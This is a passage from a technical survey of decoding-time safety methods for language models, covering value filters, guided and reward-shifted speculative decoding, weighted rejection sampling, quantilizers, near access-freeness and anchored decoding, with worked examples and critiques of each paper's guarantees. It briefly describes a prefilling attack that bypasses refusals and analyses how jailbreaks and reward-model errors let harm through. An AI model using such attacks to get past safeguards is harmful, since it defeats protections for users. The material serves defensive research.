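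Exact values give a much stronger result, which is that every reply is harmless ("almost surely safe" in probability theory). A finished text has a value of 1 if it is harmless and 0 if it is harmful, so any threshold above zero blocks the last token of every harmful text. Once one token has passed, the filter also never runs out of tokens it can allow. The value of a prefix is an average over its next tokens, so if the prefix is at or above the threshold, at least one continuation is too. The guarantee is this strong because exact values include a perfect judgement of every finished text, so it has little bearing on a filter with learned estimates.

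The filter can also interfere with replies that would have been harmless anyway. For a prompt on which the base model's replies are harmless with probability $V_0$, Einbinder and colleagues bound the share of harmless replies that fall below the threshold at some point:

$$\Pr\big(V_t<c\text{ for some }t\mid\text{harmless ending}\big)\le\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-V_0}{V_0}.$$

The proof follows the odds of harm, $(1-V_t)/V_t$, along replies that end harmlessly. On average these odds don't rise from one token to the next, so by Ville's inequality the probability that they ever reach $k$ times their starting value is at most $1/k$. If 99 per cent of replies are harmless, a threshold of 0.5 affects at most about 1 per cent of the harmless ones, and a threshold of 0.9 at most about 9 per cent. If a jailbreak has reduced $V_0$ to one half, the bound for a threshold of 0.5 is 100 per cent.

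This bound also requires exact values. For a learned estimate, Einbinder and colleagues choose the threshold by conformal risk control, which calibrates a decision rule on held-out examples. They calibrate on harmless replies, setting the threshold so that the expected share of needless interventions stays below a chosen level. This guarantee holds however poor the estimate is, provided that new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. It protects helpfulness, but neither the improvement in safety nor the floor has a corresponding guarantee for learned estimates.

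A threshold limits the effect of some estimation errors. Alternative methods multiply each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V}$, where $V$ is the estimate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. If each estimate may be off by 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 10, the errors can shift the distribution of a single token by up to 0.46 in total variation distance. The filter's output changes only if an error moves a token across the threshold, though the filter can be the less stable method when many tokens lie close to the threshold. The exponential rule also doesn't produce the tilted distribution over whole texts, which requires averaging $e^{\lambda s}$ over the possible endings. With $\lambda=10$, a token that leads to harm half the time should get half the weight of a safe one, but the exponential rule gives it 1/148.

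In the implementation, the decoder draws several candidate tokens from the base model and keeps the first one that passes. If they all fail, it uses the one with the highest estimate. The text can therefore continue below the threshold, which the theory excludes. A small network that reads the model's hidden state provides the estimates. One experiment compared the filter with the exponential rule on three public sets of prompts and found these rates of harmful replies:

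| Prompts | Base model | Exponential rule | Value filter | Needless interventions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 16% | 9.5% | 6.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 24% | 20.5% | 6.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 14% | 11.5% | 7.5% | 65% |

The last column gives the calibrated limit on the share of harmless replies the filter may change, and Einbinder and colleagues report that actual rates stay close to this limit. So where the filter lowered the rate of harm in this experiment, it also changed roughly half or more of the harmless replies, though some of those changes may be slight. Across their wider tests, the filter's replies stayed closer to the base model's than those of the rival methods did.

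They also added random noise to the estimates. Even when the noise varied twice as much as the estimates, 87.5 to 94.5 per cent of the filter's replies were harmless, which was still a higher share than the base model's. Small preferences repeated over many tokens might explain this, or the selection procedure might, for reasons unrelated to the estimates, favour replies that the judge considers safe. A run with noise alone would help distinguish these explanations. The same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled the training data for the estimates and judged the final replies, so any kind of harm that it consistently misses would not show up in the measured rates.

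## Importance weights and rewards: aiming at a safer distribution than either model's

Since an exact speculative decoder is only as safe as its large model, some decoders aim at a distribution that neither model has, namely the large model's distribution $p$ tilted by a reward:

$$p_\lambda(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}.$$

A separate model supplies the reward $r$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it counts. Suppose harmless texts score 1 and harmful ones 0. With $\lambda=5$, the odds of harm fall by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, so a harm rate of 1 per cent becomes about one in 15,000. However, the tilt makes harmful texts that the reward model wrongly scores as 1 very slightly more common.

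This distribution is the optimum of the KL-penalised reward training described earlier, with $\lambda$ in place of $1/\beta$, but a decoder can approach it without any training. In soft best-of-$n$, the large model generates $n$ replies and the decoder picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. Generating all $n$ replies with the large model takes a lot of compute, which raises the question of whether a smaller draft model could generate them instead.

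### Writing the target over the draft model

Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, show that it can, as long as the decoder corrects for the draft model's own preferences. Multiplying and dividing by the draft distribution $q$ gives

$$p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}=q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,e^{\lambda r(x)}=q(x)\,e^{\lambda\tilde r(x)},\qquad \tilde r(x)=r(x)+\frac1\lambda\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

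The tilted target is therefore also a tilted version of the draft distribution, with the log-ratio added to the reward. The draft model generates $n$ candidates, the large model scores them all in parallel, and the decoder picks one with probability proportional to its importance weight $w=e^{\lambda\tilde r}=(p/q)\,e^{\lambda r}$.

In this version of the earlier three-token example, A, B and C are complete replies, with $p=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$ and $q=(0.2,0.3,0.5)$. C is harmful and scores 0, A and B score 1, and $e^\lambda=10$.

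| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, $p$ | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Draft model, $q$ | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Weight, $(p/q)\,e^{\lambda r}$ | 25 | 10 | 0.4 |
| $q$ times weight | 5 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Tilted target | 0.610 | 0.366 | 0.024 |

Both models give C a far higher probability than the target does. Using the reward without the log-ratio would give C a probability of 0.09, because the draft model's bias toward C would carry over.

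The decoder approaches the target distribution only as the number of candidates grows. With one candidate there is nothing to choose between, so C appears half the time, as it does under the draft model. C appears 26 per cent of the time with two candidates, 9.6 per cent with four and 3.3 per cent with ten, compared with 2.4 per cent in the limit.

### How many candidates are enough

The main theorem of Geuter and colleagues assumes coverage, meaning that $p(x)/q(x)$ has a finite maximum. The draft model must be able to write everything that the large model can. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and

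$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\big(\chi^2(p\|q)+1\big)\,e^{2\lambda R}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1},\qquad \chi^2(p\|q)+1=\sum_x\frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)},$$

then the output distribution $\pi$ satisfies $\mathrm{KL}(p_\lambda\|\pi)\le\varepsilon$. In the example, the sum is 1.63 and $e^{2\lambda}$ is 100, so a KL of 0.1 nats calls for 1,540 candidates.

That number is pessimistic. An intermediate step of the proof gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\lambda\|\pi)\le\ln\Big(1+\frac{\rho-1}{n}\Big),\qquad \rho=\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]}{\mathbb{E}_q[w]^2},$$

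where $\rho$ measures how uneven the weights are. Here it is 2.31, and 13 candidates are enough. The theorem replaces $\rho$ with an upper limit that is easier to state but ignores how high the rewards usually are.

This divergence runs in the wrong direction for safety, because the limits on harm described earlier use the divergence of the decoder from the reference. If the target never produces harm, a reverse KL of $\varepsilon$ still allows the decoder a harm rate of up to $1-e^{-\varepsilon}$, which is 9.5 per cent at 0.1 nats. This upper bound falls only in proportion to $1/n$, so lowering it to one in a million in the example would take about 1.3 million candidates. The true harm rate is often much lower than the bound. In the example, the theorem's bound on C is 16 per cent with 13 candidates, but C's actual rate is only 3.3 per cent with ten.

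### When the draft rarely writes what the target prefers

Now suppose a jailbreak works much better on the draft model than on the large one, so that $q=(0.001,0.001,0.998)$ while $p$ and the rewards stay the same. Coverage still holds, since $p/q$ never exceeds 500, and the tilted target still gives C a probability of only 2.4 per cent. But 98 per cent of the time, all ten candidates are C, and the decoder has to return one of them. Even with 500 candidates, all of them are C more than a third of the time. The sharper bound calls for about 4,800 candidates.

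When every candidate is C, the problem can't be detected from the weights. They are all equal, so the usual diagnostic, the *effective sample size* $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, takes its best possible value of ten. In the rare batch that contains an A, its weight of 5,000 is far larger than the others, which are 0.2 each. An average over such weights is correct only because a few enormous values make up for many tiny ones.

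Estimates of $\chi^2$ have the same weakness. Geuter and colleagues estimated it from 64 drafts per step on 50 mathematics problems, and found averages of 1.48 for one pair of models and 3.91 for another, with maxima of 109 and 155. In the jailbreak example, all 64 drafts would be C 88 per cent of the time, and the estimate would then be 0.64, when the true value is 339. A low estimate is thus weak evidence of coverage on prompts chosen to make coverage fail.

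Longer replies make the problem worse because the log-ratios add up. If the original three probabilities held independently at every position, the sum of $p^2/q$ would grow from 1.63 for one token to about 17,500 for 20 tokens. This makes it hard to weight whole replies written by a draft model, so Geuter and colleagues apply their method to one reasoning step at a time, each ending at a blank line.

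However, each step has its own normalising constant, so even perfect sampling at every step would distort the tilted distribution over whole texts, just as masking does. The theorem covers only a single step after a given prefix.

### Guided speculative inference as tested

The full method adds a threshold. If the chosen step has a tilted reward below 0.5, the decoder discards it, the large model generates $n$ new candidates, and soft best-of-$n$ picks one of those. The theorem doesn't cover this rejection step, which stops the output from converging to the tilted target. If $n$ is very large and the decoder rejects a fraction $f$ of steps, a step that passes the threshold is $1+f$ times as likely as under the tilted target, and a step that fails is $f$ times as likely.

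In the three-reply example, this lowers C from 2.4 to 0.06 per cent. Harm that the reward model misses increases instead. With 16 candidates and a pair of Qwen3 models, the decoder rejected 8.5 per cent of steps, and a factor of 1.085 at each of 27 steps compounds to a factor of about nine.

Geuter and colleagues also state that the gap in true reward between the target and the full method shrinks to zero, but their argument bounds the gap on only one side. If steps above the threshold are better than average, the full method does at least as well as the target in the limit, and it may do better.

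The experiments used much stronger tilting than the theorem can cover with a practical number of candidates. Geuter and colleagues give an example with $\chi^2=2$ and $\lambda=1$, where the theorem guarantees 0.1 nats from 201 candidates. But they ran their tests with $\lambda=20$ and at most 256 candidates, while the same formula requires more than $10^{18}$. They don't recommend the bound as a guide to settings. With the sharper version, about 100 candidates suffice if half of the large model's steps earn almost full reward.

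Guided speculative inference got 66.9 per cent of answers right on five mathematics and science benchmarks, with 16 candidates and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model drafting for a 14-billion-parameter one. Soft best-of-$n$ scored 58.5 per cent with the draft model and 69.4 per cent with the large one. Guided speculative inference produced 51 per cent more steps per second than soft best-of-$n$ with the large model.

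The log-ratio can catch an error that the reward model misses. In one solution, the draft model rounded 233/43 to 5.5, and the reward model gave that step 0.998 out of 1, but the tilted reward was only 0.148. At $\lambda=20$, this gap means the large model assigned the step a probability about 24 million times lower than the draft model did. The log-ratio also sometimes rejects correct steps only because the large model would have worded them differently. None of the tests involved harmful requests.

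### Sequence weights that repair a token-level mask

Importance weights can also correct the bias of a mask. As shown earlier, masking raises the probability of each surviving text by a factor of $1/\prod_t Z_t$, where $Z_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at position $t$. Weighting each masked text by $\prod_t Z_t$ undoes this.

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the correction with two-letter strings. The model starts with "a" 90 per cent of the time, and only "aa" and "ba" are valid. After "a" it writes another "a" with probability 0.01, and after "b" it writes "a" with probability 0.99. Masking therefore produces "aa" 90 per cent of the time. Multiplying each string's share by its weight, 0.01 for "aa" and 0.99 for "ba", gives 0.009 and 0.099. Normalising these gives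 "aa" its correct share of 8.3 per cent.

Computing $Z_t$ exactly means testing every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. Adaptive weighted rejection sampling avoids this in four steps:

1. Draw a token from the model. If it fails the test, remove it from the vocabulary, rescale the rest and draw again.
2. Keep the first token that passes. It follows the masked distribution exactly.
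3. Continue drawing in the same way until a token passes for the second time. The token from step 2 stays in the vocabulary and may come up again.
4. Estimate $Z_t$ as $(1-\psi)/(m+1)$, where $\psi$ is the total probability removed before the first success and $m$ is the number of tokens removed in all.

In a vocabulary with one valid token of probability 0.6 and one invalid token of probability 0.4, the estimate is 1 if the first two draws are both valid (probability 0.36), 0.5 if the invalid token comes between the two successes (0.24), and 0.3 if it comes first (0.4). The average is 0.36 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.6, which is the true value. A more obvious estimate, one divided by the number of draws that ordinary rejection sampling needs, would average 0.77.

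A sampler that returns a text $x$ with a random weight $w$ is *properly weighted* for a target $p^*$ if, for every function $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}[w\,f(x)]=Z\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^*}[f(x)].$$

Here $p^*$ is the model's distribution restricted to valid texts, and $Z$ is the chance that an unmasked text is valid. Setting $f=1$ shows that the average weight is an unbiased estimate of $Z$. If $f$ is 1 for texts in the harmful set $H$ and 0 otherwise, the average of $wf$ is an unbiased estimate of $Z\,p^*(H)$. Both estimates are unbiased for any number of samples.

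But a user needs one text, and its distribution is correct only in the limit of infinitely many samples. The decoder generates several texts and picks one with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight. That total is random, and a ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased. In the two-letter example, the decoder returns "aa" 90 per cent of the time with one sample, 60 per cent with five and 39 per cent with ten, whereas the correct figure is 8.3 per cent.

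Sequential Monte Carlo speeds up convergence for longer texts. The decoder extends several partial texts in parallel and multiplies each one's weight by its estimated $Z_t$ after every token. When the weights become too uneven, it drops texts with low weights and duplicates those with high ones. This helps only if texts that are going wrong get a low $Z_t$ while the pool still contains better ones.

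Lipkin and colleagues tested the method with five parallel texts and versions of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | No constraint | Token-level constraint only | With sequence weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| JSON documents | 68.3% | 78.1% | 90.3% |
| Inferring a planner's goal | 3.2% | 18.0% | 52.8% |
| Strings matching a pattern | 57.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The large gain on the third task is partly due to its constraint, which checks each answer against a correct plan. Pattern matching showed no such gain because its token-level test was already accurate. It ran about 50 times faster than with a full mask, since the sampler usually tests only two or three tokens per position.

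The method works with any yes-or-no test, so a slow safety classifier could supply the constraint. However, the weights would not correct for harmful texts that the classifier misses.

### Accepting on reward alone

The reward-threshold decoder in *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* leaves out $p/q$ altogether. If it keeps a drafted step with probability $\omega(r)$, its output is the mixture

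$$\pi(x)=\omega(r(x))\,q(x)+\nu\,p(x),\qquad \nu=1-\mathbb{E}_q[\omega].$$

The paper claims that the average reward is at least the draft model's if $\omega$ never decreases with the reward and the large model's average reward is at least as high as the draft's. This follows because replacing the large model's average reward with the draft's cannot raise the total. The replacement leaves $\mathbb{E}_q[r]$ plus the covariance of $\omega$ and $r$, which cannot be negative because $\omega$ never decreases with $r$.

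The paper also states that, for a given limit on how often the decoder may call the large model, the best rule is the highest threshold that respects the limit. This holds if the limit is tight enough to force the decoder to keep drafts that are worse than the large model's average step. Under a looser limit, the highest permitted threshold rejects drafts that are better than that average. In the three-reply example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, if the decoder may call the large model for up to 80 per cent of steps, this threshold keeps only A and gives an average reward of 0.816. Keeping B as well gives 0.855.

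Neither result bounds harm relative to the large model. With the original rewards, the decoder keeps A and B and replaces C with a draw from $p$, so it produces C 10 per cent of the time, half the large model's rate. If the reward model wrongly gives C a score of 1, the decoder accepts every draft and produces C 50 per cent of the time. With the same error, guided speculative inference without its threshold would approach the large model's 20 per cent, because the log-ratio still lowers C's weight.

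The gap can be far larger for a rare harm. Suppose one in a million of the large model's steps is harmful, compared with 10 per cent of the draft model's, and the reward model accepts one in 20 of the harmful draft steps. Then at least 0.5 per cent of the output steps are harmful, 5,000 times the large model's rate, yet the guarantee on average reward still holds.

The method works well where the reward model is good. On the MATH500 benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter draft model paired with a 72-billion-parameter model solved 88.0 per cent of problems. The large model alone solved 85.6 per cent and used about 4.4 times as much computation. On open-ended chat prompts with a general reward model, a smaller pair won 18.9 per cent of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, while its large model alone won 24.5 per cent and its draft model alone won 7.1 per cent. In tests by Geuter and colleagues with 4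 or 16 candidates per step, 95 to 98 per cent of drafted steps passed the reward threshold, so the output was close to the draft model's.

### A draft model trained on the reward

A decoder can also run without a reward model if training has already built the reward into the draft model. In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a copy of a small model with distribution $q$ on human preferences. They assume that the copy follows $q_r(x)=q(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}/Z_q$. The copy drafts the tokens, and a large model that was not trained on those preferences checks them.

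The exact rule reproduces $p$, so it would remove the benefit of that training. It would also be slow. In one pair of models, training the draft lowered the acceptance rate from 33 to 8 per cent. The method therefore accepts a token with probability $\min(1,p/q)$, where $q$ is the original small model's probability, even though the trained copy $q_r$ proposed the token. After a rejection, it draws from the positive part of $q_r\,(p/q-1)$, rescaled to sum to 1. Li and colleagues claim that the output follows the tilted target $p_\lambda$, the optimum of reward training.

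The proof covers one token, and it treats $q\,e^{\lambda r}$ and $p\,e^{\lambda r}$ as if each already summed to 1. With the normalising constants restored,

$$q_r(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=k\,p_\lambda(x),\qquad k=\frac{Z_p}{Z_q},$$

where $Z_p$ is the constant for the large model. The argument needs $k=1$, which generally fails when one model earns more reward than the other. The three-reply example, read as a single token, has $Z_p=8.2$ and $Z_q=5.5$, so $k=1.49$:

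| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained draft, $q_r$ | 0.364 | 0.545 | 0.091 |
| Reward-shifted speculative sampling | 0.418 | 0.545 | 0.036 |
| Tilted target, $p_\lambda$ | 0.610 | 0.366 | 0.024 |

The harmful token C is 1.49 times as likely as under the target. When $k$ is above 1, no token's probability can exceed its target probability by more than this factor, but the factor applies again at each position.

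The single-token error has a remedy. The constant $k$ equals $\sum_x p(x)\,q_r(x)/q(x)$, which a decoder can compute from the three next-token distributions. It could then apply ordinary exact verification to the target $p\,q_r/(q\,k)$. Over a whole text, this repaired decoder would produce

$$\pi(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}}{Z_q\prod_t k_t},$$

where $k_t$ is the constant at position $t$. The product varies between texts, so the output still isn't the tilted target. The underlying reason is that the trained draft's next-token probabilities reflect how the small model would finish each text, and the correct ones depend on how the large model would finish it.

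Li and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to verify that preference training produces exactly $q_r$. To compensate, they raise $q_r$ to a power in the recovery rule. They find that powers below 0.5 give the highest reward, although their theorem requires a power of 1.

They also compare average rewards on a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. With Llama 3 8B, their decoder scored 6.14, compared with 4.85 and 5.62 for two versions of the large model trained on preferences. They read this as support for the theorem, but a high average reward doesn't show that a decoder follows a particular distribution. Picking the best of ten replies scored even higher, at 6.37.

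The control in the same experiment is a reason for caution about the reported improvements. Standard speculative sampling should match the large model's average reward, apart from noise. With the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, it scored 2.00 while the large model scored 3.21. With the 13-billion-parameter model, it scored 3.85 while the large model scored 3.13. The improvements credited to the new method on these two models, 0.67 and 0.93, are similar in size to these discrepancies, and the results come from a single run.

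### Two safety decoders judged by their results

Two other systems use drafting for safety and report results against attacks, without a theorem about the output distribution.

In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) make the draft model safer than the large model. They train the draft model to stop partway through a harmful reply, and test this with a prefilling attack, in which the attacker supplies the first 20 tokens of the reply and the model continues from there. This gets past any refusal that depends on the opening words. In their example, the draft model is TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and the large model is Llama 2 (13 billion).

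The decoder blends the two models' next-token distributions as $P_{\text{large}}+\alpha\,(P_{\text{small}}-P_{\text{large}})$, restricts the blend to a short list of tokens, rescales it, and samples from the result. Wang and colleagues found that with one fixed rule for choosing the list, a large $\alpha$ badly hurt the model's performance on mathematics and a small one gave too little protection. The decoder therefore switches between two rules for choosing the list according to the *match ratio*, the share of recent tokens that the small model drafted and the blend accepted. In the example, it measures this ratio over seven tokens at a time.

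When the ratio is high, the list contains the tokens that both models rank highly. If the large model's highest-ranked tokens are missing from that overlap, the list contains the large model's top tokens instead. When the ratio is low, the list is the union of both models' top tokens, so it can include a refusal even if the large model ranks it low. Wang and colleagues report that the decoder passes the safety property on to the large model, keeps that model helpful and runs faster. For Vicuna, a less secure model, the decoder sometimes protected better than fine-tuning the large model directly.

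The match ratio measures disagreement between the models, which signals danger only when the small model refuses and the large one complies. If an attack succeeds against both models, the ratio stays high and the decoder favours usefulness. The blend also limits how much safety the small model can add. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, any token on the list keeps at least $1-\alpha$ times its probability under the large model, however firmly the small model refuses.

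In *SafeSpec*, safety comes from the large model. The draft model writes a segment, and the large model reads it once to produce two scores. One grades quality from 0 to 9, and the other comes from a small network that uses the large model's hidden state at the end of the segment to estimate whether the text so far is safe. If the segment is safe but poor, the large model rewrites it. If it looks unsafe, the decoder goes back to an earlier point, inserts a sentence telling the model to check for harm and refuse if necessary, and has the draft model write $K$ new candidates. The decoder keeps the candidate with the highest safety score.

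According to the paper, if each candidate passes the safety threshold with probability $s$, at least one of $K$ passes with probability $1-(1-s)^K$. For $s=0.05$ and $K=10$, that is about 40 per cent. Going back and adding the reminder are meant to raise $s$.

The formula is correct for independent candidates, but it counts harmful candidates that pass as well as safe ones. Suppose 5 per cent of candidates are safe and pass, and 1 per cent are harmful and pass. If the two kinds score alike, one in six of the passing segments the decoder keeps is harmful, whatever the value of $K$. Picking the highest score makes this worse if the network's mistakes tend to have high scores. The network learned from labels by another classifier, Qwen3Guard, so it may well miss the same kinds of harmful text.

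*SafeSpec* reports a 15 per cent reduction in successful attacks with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and a 1.7-billion-parameter draft model, and harmless requests still ran 2.06 times as fast as without drafting. Adding safety prompts to an ordinary speculative decoder left the attack success rate above 30 per cent. Without a bound relative to some reference distribution, we cannot infer from these figures how the decoder would perform against attacks outside the test set.

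## Guarantees relative to a trusted model: budgets, overlap and abstention

The bounds described earlier hold for every set of texts at once, so a decoder that stays close enough to a trusted model needs no definition of harm. Staying close also limits how far the decoder can improve on that model.

### Quantilizers

The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor described a simple method of this kind, the quantilizer, in 2016. It ranks the texts that a trusted model might write by some score, keeps the top fraction $f$ of the probability, and samples from what is left in the trusted model's own proportions. Rescaling divides each remaining probability by $f$. With $p$ as the trusted distribution,

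$$\pi(x)\le\frac{p(x)}{f}\quad\text{for every text } x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\pi(H)\le\frac{p(H)}{f}.$$

If $f$ is 0.1, a one-in-a-million harm becomes at most a one-in-100,000 harm. The rate reaches this limit if every harmful text ranks in the top tenth. A system that picks the highest-scoring text has no such limit, because that text may be harmful.

Generating $n$ texts with the trusted model and keeping the best one gives a similar guarantee. This procedure can return a text $x$ only if at least one of the $n$ draws is $x$, so it returns $x$ with probability at most $n\,p(x)$.

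The drawback is that a quantilizer can only choose among replies the trusted model would sometimes write. If one in 1,000 of the trusted model's replies solves the user's problem, finding it requires an $f$ of about 0.001, which raises the limit on the probability of a harm from one in a million under the trusted model to one in 1,000. If only one reply in a billion solves the problem, the limit is 100 per cent.

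### Near access-freeness

Sometimes no single model can be trusted to avoid every kind of harm, but for each kind there is at least one model that can be trusted to avoid it. Vyas and colleagues study this problem for copyright, where a model trained on a novel may recite it but a model trained without the novel could reproduce it only by chance. They call a decoder *$k$-near access-free* if, on every prompt and for every protected work, its output diverges by at most $k$ from that of a model trained without the work.

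Training a separate model for each work would be impractical. They therefore split the training data in half and train one model on each half. If each work appears in only one document, at least one of the two models has never seen it. The decoder must then stay close to both models, $p_1$ and $p_2$, since nobody knows in advance which work a prompt will bring up. One way is to take the smaller of the two probabilities for every text:

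$$\pi(x)=\frac{\min(p_1(x),p_2(x))}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x\min(p_1(x),p_2(x)).$$

Each text is then at most $1/Z$ times as likely as it is under either model. The sum $Z$, called the *overlap* of the two models, equals $1-\mathrm{TV}(p_1,p_2)$. It also determines the acceptance rate in exact verification.

A second construction uses the geometric mean, $\sqrt{p_1(x)\,p_2(x)}$, rescaled to sum to 1. If its values add up to $G$ before rescaling, the output's KL divergences from the two models add up to $2\ln(1/G)$, so neither can exceed that amount.

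Suppose each model outputs a different memorised novel half the time, and otherwise both produce the same ordinary texts. Their overlap is 0.5. Each novel has zero probability under one of the models, so both constructions remove the novels and make ordinary texts twice as likely.

A rejection-sampling version works with complete texts. A third model $p_0$, which may have been trained on all the data, generates a text $x$. The decoder accepts it if $p_0(x)\le e^{k}p_i(x)$ for both safe models, and otherwise starts again. If it accepts a fraction $\nu$ of texts, no text is more than $e^{k}/\nu$ times as likely in its output as under either safe model. A smoother version accepts with probability $\min(1,\,e^{k}p_1/p_0,\,e^{k}p_2/p_0)$. When $k=0$ and $p_0=p_1$, its output distribution is exactly the minimum construction.

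In an experiment with small images, Vyas and colleagues added enough copies of two pictures to the training data to make up about 2 per cent of it. The rejection sampler discarded 3.5 per cent of the full model's images, and none of 2,000 images it returned was a copy. But the threshold was 500 bits, so the guarantee allows an image to be about $10^{151}$ times as likely as under the safe model.

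Even with that factor, the bound may be informative for copying. Vyas and colleagues estimate that a model that has never seen a particular picture would generate it with probability around $2^{-7680}$, and multiplying this by $2^{501}$ still leaves less than $2^{-7000}$. The argument works because the event is one exact image. It doesn't carry over to a harm such as "any working recipe for a poison", which covers a huge number of texts, because a safe model might produce one of them once in a million replies.

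Their language experiment shows the same contrast. It applied the minimum construction to each token, using two models with 350 million parameters. The logarithm of the cap averaged 0.228 per token, about 7 per cent of the entropy of the next token. The probability of any one long passage therefore falls with length much faster than the cap rises. But a harm with a fixed chance of one in a million does not become less likely with length, and at that average rate its limit would reach 100 per cent in fewer than 100 tokens.

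### Anchored decoding, step by step

He and colleagues let the user choose the budget. Their decoder, anchored decoding, combines a safe model $p$, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, with a more capable risky model $p_r$ that may have memorised protected works. The user sets a nominal allowance of $k$ nats per token and a maximum length $T$, for a total budget of $K=kT$. The decoder then works as follows:

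1. It reads the prompt with both models and calculates $\ln(p_r/p)$ for each token, counting negative values as zero. The average of the five largest values is the *prefix debt*, which the decoder subtracts from the budget.
2. At position $t$, it calculates the available budget $k_t$, which is $tk$ minus the debt and everything spent so far, or zero if the result is negative.
3. Among all next-token distributions with a KL divergence of at most $k_t$ from the safe model, it finds the one closest to the risky model.
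4. It samples a token and adds the KL divergence of the chosen distribution to the amount spent.

The third step has a simple solution, a weighted geometric mean of the two models:

$$\pi(x\mid x_{<t})\propto p(x\mid x_{<t})^{1-\beta}\,p_r(x\mid x_{<t})^{\beta}.$$

The decoder samples from the risky model ($\beta = 1$) if the budget $k_t$ is at least that model's divergence from the safe model, and from the safe model ($\beta = 0$) if the budget is zero. Otherwise, a numerical search finds the $\beta$ at which the decoder's divergence from the safe model equals $k_t$.

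Suppose the next word of a memorised novel has a probability of 0.99 under the risky model and 0.01 under the safe one. Following the risky model fully would use 4.5 nats. If only 1.5 nats are allowed, the word appears 47 per cent of the time. Ten such words in a row, with 1.5 nats allowed for each, appear about once in 1,700 attempts, whereas under the risky model they would appear 90 per cent of the time.

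Carrying over unused budget changes this result. If the two models agree on 20 ordinary tokens, the decoder accumulates 30 nats and can then follow the risky model completely for the next ten memorised words. The prefix debt has the opposite effect. With an allowance of 1.5 nats per token, a debt of 8 nats makes the decoder use only the safe model for the first five tokens. He et al. found that copied passages usually begin early in a reply, so caution helps most there.

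At each position, the decoder either adds no divergence or keeps the running total within $tk$ minus the debt, so the total never exceeds $K$. The KL divergence over whole texts is the expected sum of the per-token divergences, so $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p)\le K$ for every prompt.

### Copying, fluency and usefulness

He and colleagues tested six pairs of models by asking them to continue passages from 16 copyrighted novels. They calculated how much of the gap between the risky and the safe model each method closed on six measures of copying. The results below are for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and a safe model with 1.8 billion. They use the best settings among those that closed at least 75 per cent of the gap. TokenSwap, a rival method, takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" from the small model.

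| | Correct claims in biographies | Fluency (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model | 9% | 3.0 |
| Risky model | 52% | 4.0 |
| TokenSwap | 44% | 3.8 |
| Anchored decoding | 53% | 4.0 |

Anchored decoding was about 1.1 times slower than the risky model alone. Spreading the budget with banking gave a better trade-off than either a fixed allowance for each token or following the risky model until the budget ran out. The method suppresses some rare facts, because a fact that only the larger model has learned looks much like a memorised passage. A second version works on bytes instead of tokens, for model pairs with different vocabularies.

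With a budget of 1.5 nats per token, the decoder solved 48.8 per cent of programming problems, compared with 50.6 per cent for the risky model and 1.8 per cent for the safe one. This makes the decoder useful, but it also means that the budget allows programs the safe model could almost never write, and the theorem applies equally to useful and harmful programs.

### What the budgets allow

The experiments used up to 200 tokens and allowances from 0.1 to 20 nats per token, so the total budgets ranged from 20 to 4,000 nats. Even the smallest budget exceeds the 13.8 nats calculated earlier, which would let a decoder produce a one-in-a-million harm every time.

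The table's copying example is one exact passage of 200 tokens to which the safe model gives a probability of $e^{-600}$, or 3 nats per token. The table applies the earlier conversions from divergence to harm. Its last column is for a variant of anchored decoding that limits max-divergence instead of KL.

| Allowance per token | Total budget | One-in-a-million harm, either measure | Exact passage, KL | Exact passage, max-divergence |
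|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 20 nats | no limit | 3.4% | about $10^{-252}$ |
| 1.5 nats | 300 nats | no limit | 50% | about $10^{-130}$ |
| 3 nats | 600 nats | no limit | no limit | no limit |

At 1.5 nats per token, the KL theorem would allow the decoder to recite the passage in half of all replies. The experiments provide the evidence that it copies much less. To keep the probability of a harm below 1 per cent when it is one in a million under the trusted model, the total KL budget would have to be 0.08 nats. That is about 0.0004 nats per token, roughly 240 times smaller than the smallest allowance tested.

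The max-divergence variant replaces the geometric mean with a cap on every token:

$$\pi(x\mid x_{<t})=\min\big(c\,p_r(x\mid x_{<t}),\;e^{k_t}p(x\mid x_{<t})\big),$$

where $c$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the earlier example, with 1.5 nats available, the memorised word appears at most 4.5 per cent of the time instead of 47 per cent. He and colleagues report that this variant had a better trade-off between copying and fluency but a worse one for factual accuracy. They prefer the KL version because they consider a worst-case limit too strict for copyright, where courts ask whether works are substantially similar overall.

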